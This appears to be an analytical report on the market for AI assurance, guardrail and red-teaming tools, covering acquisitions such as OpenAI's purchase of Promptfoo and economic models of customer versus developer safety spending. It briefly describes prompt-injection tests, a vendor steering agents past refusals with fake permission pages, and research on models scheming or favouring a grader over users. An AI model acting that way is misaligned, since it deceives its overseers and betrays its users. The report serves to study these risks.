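Britain is a useful comparison because it has no general AI law like the EU's. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by Britain's technology department (DSIT), counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the country. AI assurance means products and services for measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. These firms employed an estimated 12,572 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy, measured as the value of their output minus the cost of their inputs. Of the 524 firms, 84 specialised in assurance and contributed £0.36 billion of that total, and another 225 were AI developers that also sold assurance.

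According to DSIT's economic analysis, most customers wanted assurance to protect their reputation. But British demand also depends partly on regulation, since DSIT cites signs that more customers were looking to foreign rules such as the AI Act and New York's law on hiring tools. DSIT thought the sector, which it was openly trying to promote, could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035. However, *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, January 2026) found that a range of factors still limited both the supply of assurance and the demand for it.

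Assurance in this sense is largely human work. DSIT's figures come to about £80,000 of added value per employee, compared with £131,200 for British cyber security firms in the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026). The two studies differ in year and method, but one would expect such a gap if consulting and training made up much of the assurance business, and DSIT lists both among the main services on offer.

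The market for protecting AI systems against attack is much smaller. The government's 2026 analysis found 111 firms in Britain that clearly sold such protection, up from 66 a year earlier. Only 32 specialised in it. Those 32 had 417 employees and estimated revenue of £69.4 million, compared with £14.7 billion for the whole cyber security sector. The other 79 sell AI security alongside other services, and the government could not separate out that part of their business. One small firm told the researchers that it had done one AI testing job the year before and 14 or 15 in the current year.

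### What happened when the EU postponed its deadline?

The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties is a rough test of how much the law matters. Companies had 16 more months to comply for listed uses such as hiring. If these duties were the main reason to buy governance software, some companies should have put off their purchases, and spending, hiring or investment in vendors should have weakened.

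In August, a month after the delay took effect, Gartner forecast that spending on governance platforms would still grow by 77 per cent in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. It forecast slightly faster growth for the other segments in 2026, at between 81 and 87 per cent. The forecast is weak evidence of the delay's effect, because Gartner may have collected much of its data before the delay was certain.

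Hiring figures are no better a test of how much spending is due to regulation. *Europe's scale-ups are raising and hiring to build AI* reports that Axipro, a compliance company, studied European job advertisements and found 3,004 positions for people to build AI and 446 for people to govern it. Of the governance advertisements, 71.5 per cent did not mention the AI Act. Employers may want governance staff for other reasons, but KRDO's *The AI governance confidence gap*, an article written by a vendor, assumes that most of these jobs exist because of the Act and treats the omission as a failing. In the United States, GSDC's *AI Risk & Compliance Jobs Report 2026* claims that advertisements for AI risk and compliance jobs rose by 187 per cent in a year. GSDC sells professional certificates, and its figure predates the delay. Neither study compares hiring before and after the deadline moved.

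British investment figures don't show how much of the spending on these tools is due to regulation either. Dedicated cyber security firms raised £184 million in 2025, but that total covers every kind of cyber security and ends before the EU changed the law.

Many compliance teams were also short of money already. In January, the professional association ISACA (2026) published a survey of more than 1,800 privacy professionals, in which 43 per cent said their privacy budget was underfunded. Tight budgets in the autumn would therefore not show that the delay had caused them. But many professionals do worry about weaker political support. *Navigate Digital Risk Index 2026* (2026), from IAPP, another professional association, asked nearly 600 people to choose the three most important of 22 risks. The most common choice, at 24 per cent, was that politicians would give governance and compliance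 a lower priority.

Even good spending data would be hard to interpret. The EU postponed the duties but did not repeal them, so a company might keep buying to be ready for December 2027. In June, the law firm Morgan Lewis encouraged human resources teams to use the extra time to assess existing tools, build governance structures and examine vendors (*Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines*, 2026). Steady spending could therefore mean that the law hardly matters or that companies are preparing for it early.

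A large fall would have been more informative, because it would have suggested that the deadline was driving purchases. A better test would compare companies that use AI for hiring or credit with similar companies that do not. If the law drives purchases, spending should have slowed more in the first group.

Work on AI governance began before the EU AI Act applied to anyone. IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), produced with the governance vendor Credo AI, draws on a survey from spring 2024, a few months before the Act entered into force. In that survey, 77 per cent of organisations were already working on AI governance. Some were probably preparing for the Act, which the EU was then adopting, so the early start does not rule out the law as a motive.

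### Pressure from customers' questionnaires

Spending may also have continued because companies demand evidence from each other. Sharma, in *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not*, argues that many AI vendors outside the EU will feel the Act through a customer's questionnaire before they hear from a regulator. Moving the legal deadline doesn't change when contracts come up for renewal, and buyers then want evidence to justify purchasing the system, using it, monitoring it and renewing the contract. In Sharma's view, the delay gives buyers more reason to ask for evidence, because they are less certain what vendors have done.

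Sharma runs a business in this field, but the experience of cyber security companies supports the argument. One small British firm told the government's researchers that about 90 per cent of its customers came because they needed security measures for a government contract or to win other work. Another sold law firms the certificates they needed to receive legal aid money, then sold them other products.

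Suppose a large corporate client asks the travel agency whether it keeps an inventory of its AI, who can stop the refund agent and how long it stores its logs. The agency can answer all three from its governance and observability platforms. If the client also asks how often the model obeys planted instructions, the agency has to test the model or get the answer from the developer. Questionnaires can therefore create demand for better models, but only if they include questions about how the model behaves and a vendor can lose the contract over a bad answer.

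This pressure comes from a client, but it is partly regulatory, because the client may be asking only because it expects to have duties of its own in 2027. A survey of the agency's motives would record "customer requirements" and so understate the law's influence. But some clients would ask the same questions without any AI law, to protect their own data.

### What developers spend on safety and compliance

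A complete account of compliance spending would also include what frontier developers spend to meet their own regulatory duties. There is no reliable public estimate of this, or of their overall spending on safety.

The best-known attempt to measure investment in safety counts staff. In March, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, compared developers' investment in safety roles to a rounding error next to what they spend on making their systems more powerful. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety, or 3.4 per cent of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of the 373 are at OpenAI and two or three are at xAI, and it is unclear which jobs qualify.

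A count of safety staff could miss much of the relevant work. It may leave out an engineer on a product team who trains a model to ignore planted instructions, or the lawyers and auditors who prepare documents for the EU. It also leaves out computing, so a small team that uses a lot of computing power could cost more than a large one that writes policy documents. Computing is a huge cost for these companies. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

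Publications are another possible measure, but companies choose what to publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* calculates safety's share of developers' published research and warns that the link between this share and their actual effort is doubtful. Documents for investors have their own bias. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's IPO filing plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety.

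The uncertainty is large compared with the market for tools. One per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would be $168 million, or $672 million a year at the same rate, which is more than twice what Gartner expects all customers to spend on governance platforms in 2026. Any estimate of the tools' share of all compliance spending, including the developers' own, would therefore be little more than a guess.

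### How much of the customers' compliance money do the tools receive?

The question is easier to answer for organisations that build on or use rented models. Besides software, they pay for staff, lawyers, consultants and certification, which together probably cost more than the software. Verdantix's *The Omnibus Might’ve Parked The EU AI Act For Now* quotes an estimate from DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, that certifying one high-risk system will cost more than €200,000 and compliance staff about €100,000 a year. The association has a reason to present the rules as expensive. Most providers of listed high-risk systems, including hiring tools, can check their own systems and may avoid much of the certification cost.

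Suppose the travel agency pays €30,000 a year for external tools to supervise its hiring system. By DIGITALEUROPE's figures, the tools would make up about 9 per cent of the first-year cost. Without certification, they would make up 23 per cent, and staff would make up almost all the rest.

These costs also cast doubt on a broader figure from Gartner. In February, it expected AI regulation to drive $1 billion in "total compliance spend" by 2030, about the same amount as it forecast for governance technology. On DIGITALEUROPE's estimate, about 3,300 high-risk systems would together cost €1 billion in their first year. Either that estimate is far too high or Gartner's figure leaves out most of the cost of staff and certification.

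Large companies' budgets also suggest that governance software accounts for less than half of spending on responsible AI. In a survey reported by Stanford HAI, 22 per cent of organisations with revenue of at least $30 billion had budgeted $50 million or more for responsible AI, including specialist staff, legal services and technical systems, whether built or bought. Six such companies would together spend more than Gartner's total for governance platforms worldwide. If the survey represented just 300 companies of that size, the 22 per cent would spend at least $3.3 billion, more than Gartner's figure for the entire market in securing AI. Companies that answer a survey about responsible AI probably spend more on it than others do, so the real total may be lower, but it would have to be far lower for governance software to account for most of it.

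External tools therefore probably receive some, but less than half, of their customers' compliance spending. Most spending on the tools also seems to have causes other than regulation, mainly security. This supports only a weak version of the spending claim. Compliance money that does not reach model developers goes largely to employees, lawyers and consultants.

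## Who sells the tools now, and are they still independent of AI developers?

Start-ups built many of the first external tools, and larger companies have since bought a lot of them. Customers of a tool bought by a security firm still aren't paying a frontier developer. When a frontier developer buys the tool, it receives that money and may also be selling safety tests for a model it trained itself.

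### Security firms bought the start-ups

*Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* (2025), by the research firm Forrester, lists eight acquisitions in 18 months. Most of the buyers sell general cybersecurity or network products.

| Buyer | Start-up | Price ($ million) | How Forrester gives the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | 650 | Single figure |
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | About 500 | Estimate |
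| Cato Networks | Aim Security | 300–350 | Range |
| Check Point | Lakera | About 300 | Approximate |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | 260 | Single figure |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | About 250 | Approximate |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | 180 | Single figure |
| Tenable | Apex Security | About 105 | Approximate |

Forrester puts the purchases' total price at more than $2.0 billion, and the listed prices add up to more than $2.5 billion. Forrester attributes the purchases to a race for skilled staff and finished products, and says buyers most wanted to avoid being the only major security vendor with nothing to offer for AI. It does not give AI regulation as a reason for buying.

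Forrester expects these tools to become features of security products that companies already use. The travel agency might then get a guardrail when it renews its firewall contract, without anyone asking how well the agency's model resists planted instructions.

Observability companies attracted large buyers in 2026. In August, Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, agreed to pay $915 million for Arize (Whiting, 2026, *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition*). That is more than any buyer on Forrester's list paid. Arize's platform stores traces and measures how often an AI application's answers are wrong. The deal had closed by 2 October (Daws, 2026, *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability*).

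Splunk says Cisco bought Galileo, another observability company, for an undisclosed price and now sells Galileo's product under the Splunk brand. ClickHouse (2026), a database company, announced in January that it had bought Langfuse, an open-source observability platform.

In November, CrowdStrike announced that it would buy Fiddler AI and Dreadnode. Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the combined price was $495 million and says Fiddler probably accounts for about four fifths of it. Fiddler tests agents before launch and filters their inputs and outputs afterwards, while Dreadnode runs simulated attacks on them. CrowdStrike will therefore sell both tests that find weaknesses in agents and filters that guard against those weaknesses.

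Other security companies made similar purchases. In June, SailPoint bought Entro for a reported $200 million (Deutscher, 2026, *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M*). In August, Fortinet announced that it would buy Virtue AI, which protects AI systems while they run and tests them automatically. Kerravala (2026), in *Fortinet’s Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation*, argues that customers need this protection continuously, partly because a developer may change a model's behaviour after the customer has tested it. On this view, unreliable models give customers a reason to buy more external tools rather than demand better models.

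### How many independent sellers remain?

New companies keep entering the market, and investors are still funding them. LangChain, which sells the tracing tool LangSmith, raised $300 million in November at a $3 billion valuation (Rojas, 2026, *A code toolkit raised $300 million this month*). That valuation is more than three times what Dynatrace paid for Arize. Harmonic Security, which checks what employees send to AI tools, raised $50 million in October. Dante Security, less than a year old, raised $10 million in November to trace workplace agents and assign each one a named human owner.

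The Agent Security Index, an online directory, listed 102 tools on 20 November and marked 28 of them as acquired or owned by a parent company. That count understates how many of the tools large companies own, because it leaves out products they built themselves.

The directory lists 17 tools in its category for guardrails and similar filters, and marks six as acquired or parent-owned. Another five come from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and three from the established network and security companies Akamai, Cloudflare and Fortinet. The remaining three are NeuralTrust, Lasso Security, which announced a $30 million funding round in September, and Vigil, which has had no new code since January 2024.

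Few of these guardrails still belong to start-ups, but most of their owners, including Check Point, CrowdStrike, F5 and SentinelOne, do not train frontier models and so have none to defend. F5 also publishes rankings of how secure different models are, which could help deployers choose between developers and so pass the demand for controllable AI on to those developers.

Security vendors have the opposite bias, because they sell more when models look dangerous. *Dante Security exits stealth with $10M to make AI agents accountable* (Dina, 2026) reports that Dante tested agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. The company says it could steer them into tasks they would normally refuse, because they treated fake web pages as real permission. It also says its product identified the person responsible in the same experiment. The weakness is plausible, but Dante designed the test and sells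 a product meant to address the problem.

An independently owned vendor can still depend on AI developers. Harmonic collects activity logs through Anthropic's Claude Compliance API, which gives outside software records of how a customer's staff use Claude. According to *Harmonic Security raises $50M to govern how employees use AI tools* (Riley, 2026), customers on the Claude Enterprise plan also get the content of conversations. Anthropic therefore decides what Harmonic can inspect through this API.

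### What developers and cloud companies sell

The largest AI and cloud companies now offer external tools of their own. The table gives examples from five of them.

| Company | Tool | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Decisions API | Checks conditions and scores text or images against a customer's rubric |
| Anthropic | Claude Compliance API | Supplies activity logs and, for some customers, conversations |
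| Google | Model Armor | Screens prompts, replies and agents' interactions, for any model |
| Microsoft | Prompt Shields | Detects attacks in users' messages and in documents |
| Amazon | Bedrock Guardrails | Filters content, masks personal data and checks replies for invented facts |

OpenAI's *Decisions* describes a component that a deployer can use to build a guardrail, rather than a complete guardrail. The travel agency could use it to check whether a draft reply contains legal advice, then write its own software to block the reply if it does.

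Google's and Amazon's guardrails also work with models from other companies. The agency could therefore keep its filter when it changes models, which makes it easier to leave a developer whose model often misbehaves. But the cloud companies have a financial interest in which developer wins, since Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google both hold stakes in Anthropic.

OpenAI, Google and Meta also publish open-weight safety classifiers (gpt-oss-safeguard, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard, respectively). When a deployer runs one on its own computers, the developer earns nothing directly and doesn't see what the classifier blocked unless the deployer reports it.

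Developers are also buying security companies. Anthropic bought Opaque Systems in October (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*). Opaque's technology lets AI systems use sensitive data while the hardware keeps it protected. That protection may reassure a hospital about its patients' records, but it does not make the model follow instructions better. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo is more relevant to controllable AI, because Promptfoo tests how models behave.

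### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

Promptfoo is a program for testing AI applications. The travel agency could write a file that lists three models, includes 200 emails with planted instructions, and defines failure as any refund to an account not on the booking. Promptfoo would send every email to each model and show the results side by side. It can also attack the application itself to find weaknesses, which is called red teaming.

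Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024. They wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that by March 2026 the company had 23 employees and more than 350,000 developers had used its software, as had teams at over a quarter of the 500 largest American companies.

On 9 March, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo. Neither company disclosed the price. CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* cites estimates from the data company PitchBook that Promptfoo had raised about $22 million and was valued at about $119 million, but OpenAI may have paid more or less.

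OpenAI (2026) said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies to build and run agents. Frontier would automatically test agents for weaknesses such as prompt injection, data leaks and misuse of tools. It would fit these tests into developers' ordinary work to help them find problems earlier. It would also produce reports that document the tests and track changes over time, to help customers meet "governance, risk, and compliance expectations". This reporting overlaps with what observability and governance platforms sell.

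The deal was still subject to the usual closing conditions when it was announced. Promptfoo said in an update dated 16 March that it had joined OpenAI, so the deal appears to have closed within about a week of the announcement.

The open-source project has survived so far. Promptfoo still publishes it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change the code, and the tool still compares OpenAI's models with those of Anthropic and other rivals. Two copies of the project page made after the purchase show 8,187 and 8,699 recorded changes to the code, so work has continued. By contrast, development of LLM Guard, an open-source filter that the Agent Security Index lists among the acquired tools, stopped in July.

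In June, OpenAI (2026) told customers that it was winding down Evals, its own testing product, and recommended Promptfoo instead. Customers who switch can keep their tests in their own files and run them on other developers' models.

### Does the money or the knowledge reach training?

When a model's developer sells an external tool, it receives compliance money that would otherwise have gone to an outside vendor. That weakens the spending claim a little, because the money no longer goes entirely to other companies. But the developer may spend it on the product team that built the tool rather than on post-training.

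The revenue from these tools is also too small to matter much. If one developer captured all the spending Gartner forecasts this year for the segment that includes most guardrails, that would equal about 3 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Selling external tools could therefore affect training mainly by changing which problems the developer has reason to fix and what it learns about failures.

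Suppose OpenAI discovers that its model often obeys instructions planted in refund emails. It could update a filter within days or train the next model to resist such instructions. If it charges separately for the filter, it earns some money from the weakness and so has a reason to leave the model as it is. But a customer who loses money through a Frontier agent will complain to OpenAI, which can retrain the model, while an outside guardrail vendor could only pass the complaint on.

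What OpenAI learns from Promptfoo depends on where customers run it. The open-source version runs on the customer's own computer. If the agency tests an OpenAI model, OpenAI receives the test emails as ordinary requests, but not the agency's verdicts on the answers. In the older Evals product, customers managed their results on OpenAI's platform. Moving customers from Evals to the open-source program may therefore give OpenAI less information about failures, unless they share their results or run the tests inside Frontier.

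Webster and D'Angelo said that OpenAI would integrate Promptfoo's core technology "within the model and infrastructure layers", which suggests the technology may be meant to influence the models themselves. But this is a plan, and OpenAI's announcement describes features of Frontier, not changes to training.

There is better evidence that outside testers can gain access to the training process through research agreements. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes earlier joint work with OpenAI that tested OpenAI's training methods against scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Apollo and OpenAI also found that, as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader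 preferred over what users had asked for. Testers could find this failure of model-level controllability only by comparing versions from different stages of training.

This work shows that test findings can reach the people who train models. But OpenAI and Apollo arranged the research between themselves, so it is not evidence that deployers' purchases of external tools have the same effect.

### Can a developer test its own model fairly?

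A company that sells both a model and a test has a reason to let its own model pass, and it could do so without falsifying results by choosing the questions. Suppose model A obeys 1 per cent of planted instructions written as direct commands and 9 per cent of those disguised as booking forms, while model B obeys 5 per cent of each. Model A would look safer if most of the test were direct commands, but model B would look safer if most were disguised instructions.

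TinyFish, a software vendor, makes this objection in its newsletter, arguing that neutrality was what Promptfoo sold and that OpenAI had announced no barrier between the open-source project and its own commercial platform. TinyFish also says that an OpenAI model grades red-team results by default. Anyone may copy the code and develop it independently, but TinyFish points out that a community of 248 contributors would be much harder to copy.

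The open code is still a real protection, because rivals can look for tests that favour OpenAI, and the agency can write its own tests and choose another grader. The agency would have less control over a closed version inside Frontier. Langfuse's founders also promised to keep their product open source when ClickHouse bought the company (Clemens, Marc and Max, 2026, *Langfuse joins ClickHouse*). ClickHouse has less reason than OpenAI to break such a promise in one developer's favour, because its main business is databases.

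The best argument for a developer owning a tool vendor is better access to the model. An outside vendor can usually test only the finished model, through the same interface as any customer. A team inside the company could examine earlier versions, internal computations and training data, and could ask colleagues to fix what it finds. If the agency learns that a model grants undeserved refunds to people who mention illness, it can add a rule for those cases, but a team with access to the training data might find out why the model does it.

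OpenAI is trying to give outside evaluators access to its internal work while preserving some of their independence. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. The protocols for these assessments cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine, among other things, whether training encourages models to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

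OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee level" access, but the actual access is narrower. Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it does not meet the pledge but considers the four partners credible and their investigations valuable.

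The developer also keeps some control over timing. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September include time to fix the problems they find before publication. OpenAI can then correct a flaw before attackers learn of it, but customers may rent the model in the meantime without knowing about the flaw. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least judge how much it could see.

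Even these assessors have ties to the market for external tools. Apollo offers a monitoring product called Watcher, and Transluce offers Docent, which analyses how agents behave. Both could benefit from what they learn inside OpenAI and have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. An agency that relies on their findings should ask who owns the assessors, what access they had and who could delay publication.

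## Does safety bought by customers reduce developers' reason to build it into models?

The travel agency's refunds showed that a filter can make a better model worth less to a customer if the filter only cuts losses, and worth more if the filter allows uses the customer would otherwise forbid. Another set of invented figures shows what can cancel or reverse each effect.

### When a filter makes a better model worth less

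Suppose a large booking site expects its AI agent to cause $1 million of losses a year, and a developer offers a new model that fails half as often. Without a filter, the new model saves the site $500,000 a year. If the site already has a filter that stops 90 per cent of the losses, only $100,000 remains and the new model saves $50,000. The filter and the better model are substitutes, and the filter cuts what the site would pay for better training by nine tenths.

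The $50,000 figure assumes that the new training fixes the same share of the failures the filter catches as of those it misses. The site would save nothing if the training fixed only failures the filter catches, and $100,000 if it fixed all the failures the filter misses. Customers with filters should therefore pay developers mainly to fix what filters miss, such as a polite reply that gives the wrong cancellation deadline.

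Growth in use can cancel the effect. If the site gives the agent ten times as much work because of the filter, losses before filtering rise to $10 million, the filter leaves $1 million, and the new model is worth $500,000 again. A filter that stops a share *f* of losses leaves the developer no worse off only if use grows by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *f*). For a filter that stops 99 per cent of losses, use must grow a hundredfold.

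### When a filter makes a better model worth more

Now suppose the site's board allows the agent to issue refunds only if expected losses are below $60,000 a year. The filter alone leaves losses of $100,000 and the new model alone leaves $500,000, so neither is enough. Together they leave $50,000, and the board agrees. The two safeguards are complements, because the new model is worth nothing to the site without the filter but is worth whatever the site earns from letting the agent issue refunds once the filter is in place.

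This result holds only for a narrow range of limits. The filter would be enough by itself if the board accepted losses of $120,000, and even both safeguards together would not be enough if it accepted only $40,000. A better filter can also reverse the result. One that stops 95 per cent of losses leaves $50,000, which satisfies the board without the new model, and adding the model then saves only another $25,000. The companies that told McKinsey that security concerns held back their agents may be in this board's position, but the survey does not show how many would still need a better model after buying a filter.

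### A weak rule on customers can make AI less safe

Developers can also predict what their customers will do about safety and adjust their own effort. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari model this as a game in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. A developer builds a general-purpose model and a customer adapts it to a particular use. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of them, and the two then agree how to divide the revenue. The developer decides how safe to make the model, and the customer decides how much safety to add. If either walks away, both earn nothing.

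Let *d* be the safety that the developer builds in and *s* the safety of the finished product. In the simplest version, revenue is *r* times *s*, because the market pays more for a safer product, and the developer receives a share δ of it. The profits are:

- **Developer:** δ*rs* − *c*₀*d*²
- **Customer:** (1 − δ)*rs* − *c*₁(*s* − *d*)²

The numbers *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how expensive safety is for each side. Because the cost terms are squared, each additional unit of safety costs more than the last.

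Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the two sides share revenue equally. Each contributes 0.25 in safety, so the product reaches 0.50. Now the regulator requires the customer, but not the developer, to reach 0.49, slightly below what the market already achieved. The developer knows that the customer must reach 0.49 even if the model arrives with no safety at all. By contributing nothing, the developer loses 0.005 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs. Total safety falls to 0.49, and the customer provides all of it for a profit just large enough to keep it in the deal.

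The table shows what other rules do if the equal shares stay fixed. Laufer and colleagues work out the first and last rows, and the other rows follow from their formulas.

| Rule | Developer's part | Customer's part | Total safety | Developer's profit | Customer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Customer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
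| Customer must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Customer must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and customer 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With these numbers, a minimum that applies only to the customer reduces total safety if it is set between 0.375 and 0.50. A higher minimum increases total safety, but the developer then contributes only enough to stop the customer walking away. Until the minimum reaches about 0.93, the developer contributes less than it would with no rule. A rule can therefore make products considerably safer while the developer puts less safety into the model.

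The developer's contribution to safety falls to zero only if the revenue shares stay fixed. In the paper's proof, the developer and customer know about the rule when they bargain, and they choose the split that maximises their combined profit. The developer then takes about 88 per cent of the revenue and contributes 0.245, almost as much as before. Total safety still falls to 0.49, and the customer earns nothing. Laufer and colleagues also prove that, with costs of this form, some weak minimum for the customer alone lowers safety under any fixed split that gives both sides a share. The range of harmful rules is wider when the developer's share is larger.

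In a second version of the game, both sides can also spend on performance. In the examples where the rule applied only to the customer, the developer consistently spent only on performance and left safety to the customer. This is the closest the theory comes to the training claim.

Rules on both sides do much better. Safety doubles, and both profits rise from 3/16 to 1/4 (last row of the table). An informal promise could not have achieved this, because each side pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue it brings in. The customer, which moves last, would earn more by doing less than it had promised, and a binding rule prevents that. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies call for regulation of their own industry.

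### Cheaper safety for customers, less from the developer

Tsoy finds no such backfiring in a market with one developer and several competing customers, such as travel agencies that rent the same model. The AI's mistakes cost the agencies money. The developer and the agencies can each reduce these mistakes by collecting examples and training the model on them. The developer trains the model first and then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies then do their own training before competing for travellers.

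The developer's examples help every agency but fit each agency's business less well than the agency's own examples would. *n* examples from the developer are worth *n*^ρ of an agency's own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5, 400 examples from the developer help an agency as much as 20 of its own. If the agency adds *k* examples, mistakes add *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β to the cost of each sale, where *b* measures how expensive mistakes are and β measures how quickly training reduces them.

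Each agency keeps adding examples until the next one would cost more than it saves. It therefore aims for a certain total and covers whatever part the developer has not supplied. While the agency does some of this work itself, the developer's contribution is worth only what it saves the agency, which is λ, the cost of one of the agency's own examples, for each example it no longer has to collect. If the agencies pay by subscription, the developer's most profitable number of examples is then:

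*n*ₛ = (*m*φρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1 − ρ))

Here *m* is the number of agencies, φ is the developer's bargaining power (the share of each agency's gain that it can capture), and λₚ is the developer's own cost per example. When the agencies' cost λ falls, the developer's investment *n*ₛ falls too. With ρ = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so halving the agencies' cost cuts the developer's investment to a quarter.

In this model, making safety cheaper for customers never raises the developer's investment in safety. That investment can stay the same, for example if the developer had no reason to do extra safety training, or if it does so much that the agencies do none. Total safety never falls, because the agencies make up for any cut by the developer and want more safety at the lower price.

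An invented market illustrates the size of these effects. Suppose it has 40 agencies, the developer captures half of their gain, and an example costs an agency twice as much as it costs the developer. Suppose also that ρ is 0.5, β is 1, and each agency initially aims for a total worth 60 of its own examples. The table gives the results of Tsoy's formulas for this market.

| Change | Developer collects | Worth to each agency | Each agency adds | Total |
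|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Agencies' own examples cost half as much | 100 | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| Mistakes cost agencies twice as much | 400 | 20 | 65 | 85 |
| Finished products must reach 80 | 400 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Developer must collect 900 | 900 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Developer's examples cost half as much | 1,600 | 40 | 20 | 60 |

In the second row, the developer does a quarter of its previous work, but the finished product is safer. So, as in the first game, evidence that AI products are becoming safer would not show that developers are training harder for safety. However, if cheaper safety also brought in another 40 agencies, the developer would collect 400 examples again.

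Even with no change, the developer collects too few examples to maximise the industry's profit. The developer and the agencies together would earn most if it collected 1,600, but it stops at 400 because it receives only half of the agencies' gain. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates its own fee after the developer has finished training. The agencies themselves tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because part of what an agency gains from a safer chatbot is business taken from its rivals.

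Competition between developers may not solve this, even though an agency could leave for a safer model. Tsoy sketches a version with several developers in which switching is possible but costly. In that version, competition lowers the fees but does not change the investment in safety.

Tsoy's results depend on the strong assumptions that customers are identical, that AI saves them money without letting any of them drive the others out of business, that safety training does not make the model less useful, and that regulators enforce every rule perfectly. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only ordinary errors that become steadily rarer with more data. The finding that total safety does not fall may therefore hold for mistaken refunds, but it does not cover an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

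### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the other paper's simplified costs and its less direct treatment of competition and bargaining. In the first game, the customer adds 0.25 however little the developer does, unless the law requires more. A weak rule therefore makes the customer compensate for the developer's neglect, which the customer would not otherwise do. In Tsoy's model, the agencies already compensate for it without a rule, so requiring them to reach a level they would have reached anyway changes nothing.

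It also matters when the payment is agreed. The first developer agrees its share of the revenue before it does any safety work, so it keeps that share even if it then does little. Tsoy's developer negotiates after training, when the agencies know what they are getting, so it earns a lower fee for a less safe model.

Real markets have features of both theoretical models. A travel agency usually pays a published price per token and does not negotiate. It can test an AI model before signing up, but it may not notice that one is twice as likely as another to obey a planted instruction. If customers cannot see such differences, a developer earns nothing from extra safety work, which is worse for safety than the conditions assumed in either theoretical model.

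### Do the results apply to filters?

In both papers, customers adapt the AI model themselves, so the results apply to bought filters only to the extent that buying a filter is like adapting the model.

A filter can be modelled as a cheaper way for the customer to add safety. In the game by Laufer and colleagues, the developer contributes 0.25 when there is no rule. If the law makes only the customer responsible for bringing total safety to 1, the developer contributes slightly more, 0.29, because otherwise the customer would walk away. If the customer's safety work then costs half as much, the customer can afford to do all of it, and the developer's contribution falls to zero while total safety stays at 1. Customer-only rules and cheap tools together therefore produce the result that the training claim predicts.

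However, a filter stops a share of the mistakes that remain after training, rather than adding training examples. Tsoy does not analyse filters, but his formulas can be extended to them, and a filter is then closer to a fall in *b*, the cost of mistakes. In the example with 40 agencies, a filter that stops 90 per cent of mistakes mostly replaces safety work by customers. Each agency cuts its own training examples from 40 to none, while the developer collects 373 instead of 400.

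Most travel agencies probably never train a model, though, so they have no training work to give up. If the agencies in the example cannot train at all, the developer collects about 1,731 examples without the filter and 373 with it, a fall of 78 per cent. The agencies' losses from mistakes also fall by 78 per cent, whereas they would fall by 90 per cent if the developer kept training as before. If the filter led to ten times as much use, the developer would again collect about 1,731 examples.

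The training claim is therefore most plausible for customers who rent a model without modifying it, buy a good filter and keep using the model about as much as before. It is weaker for customers who start using the model much more, or who would otherwise have trained it themselves.

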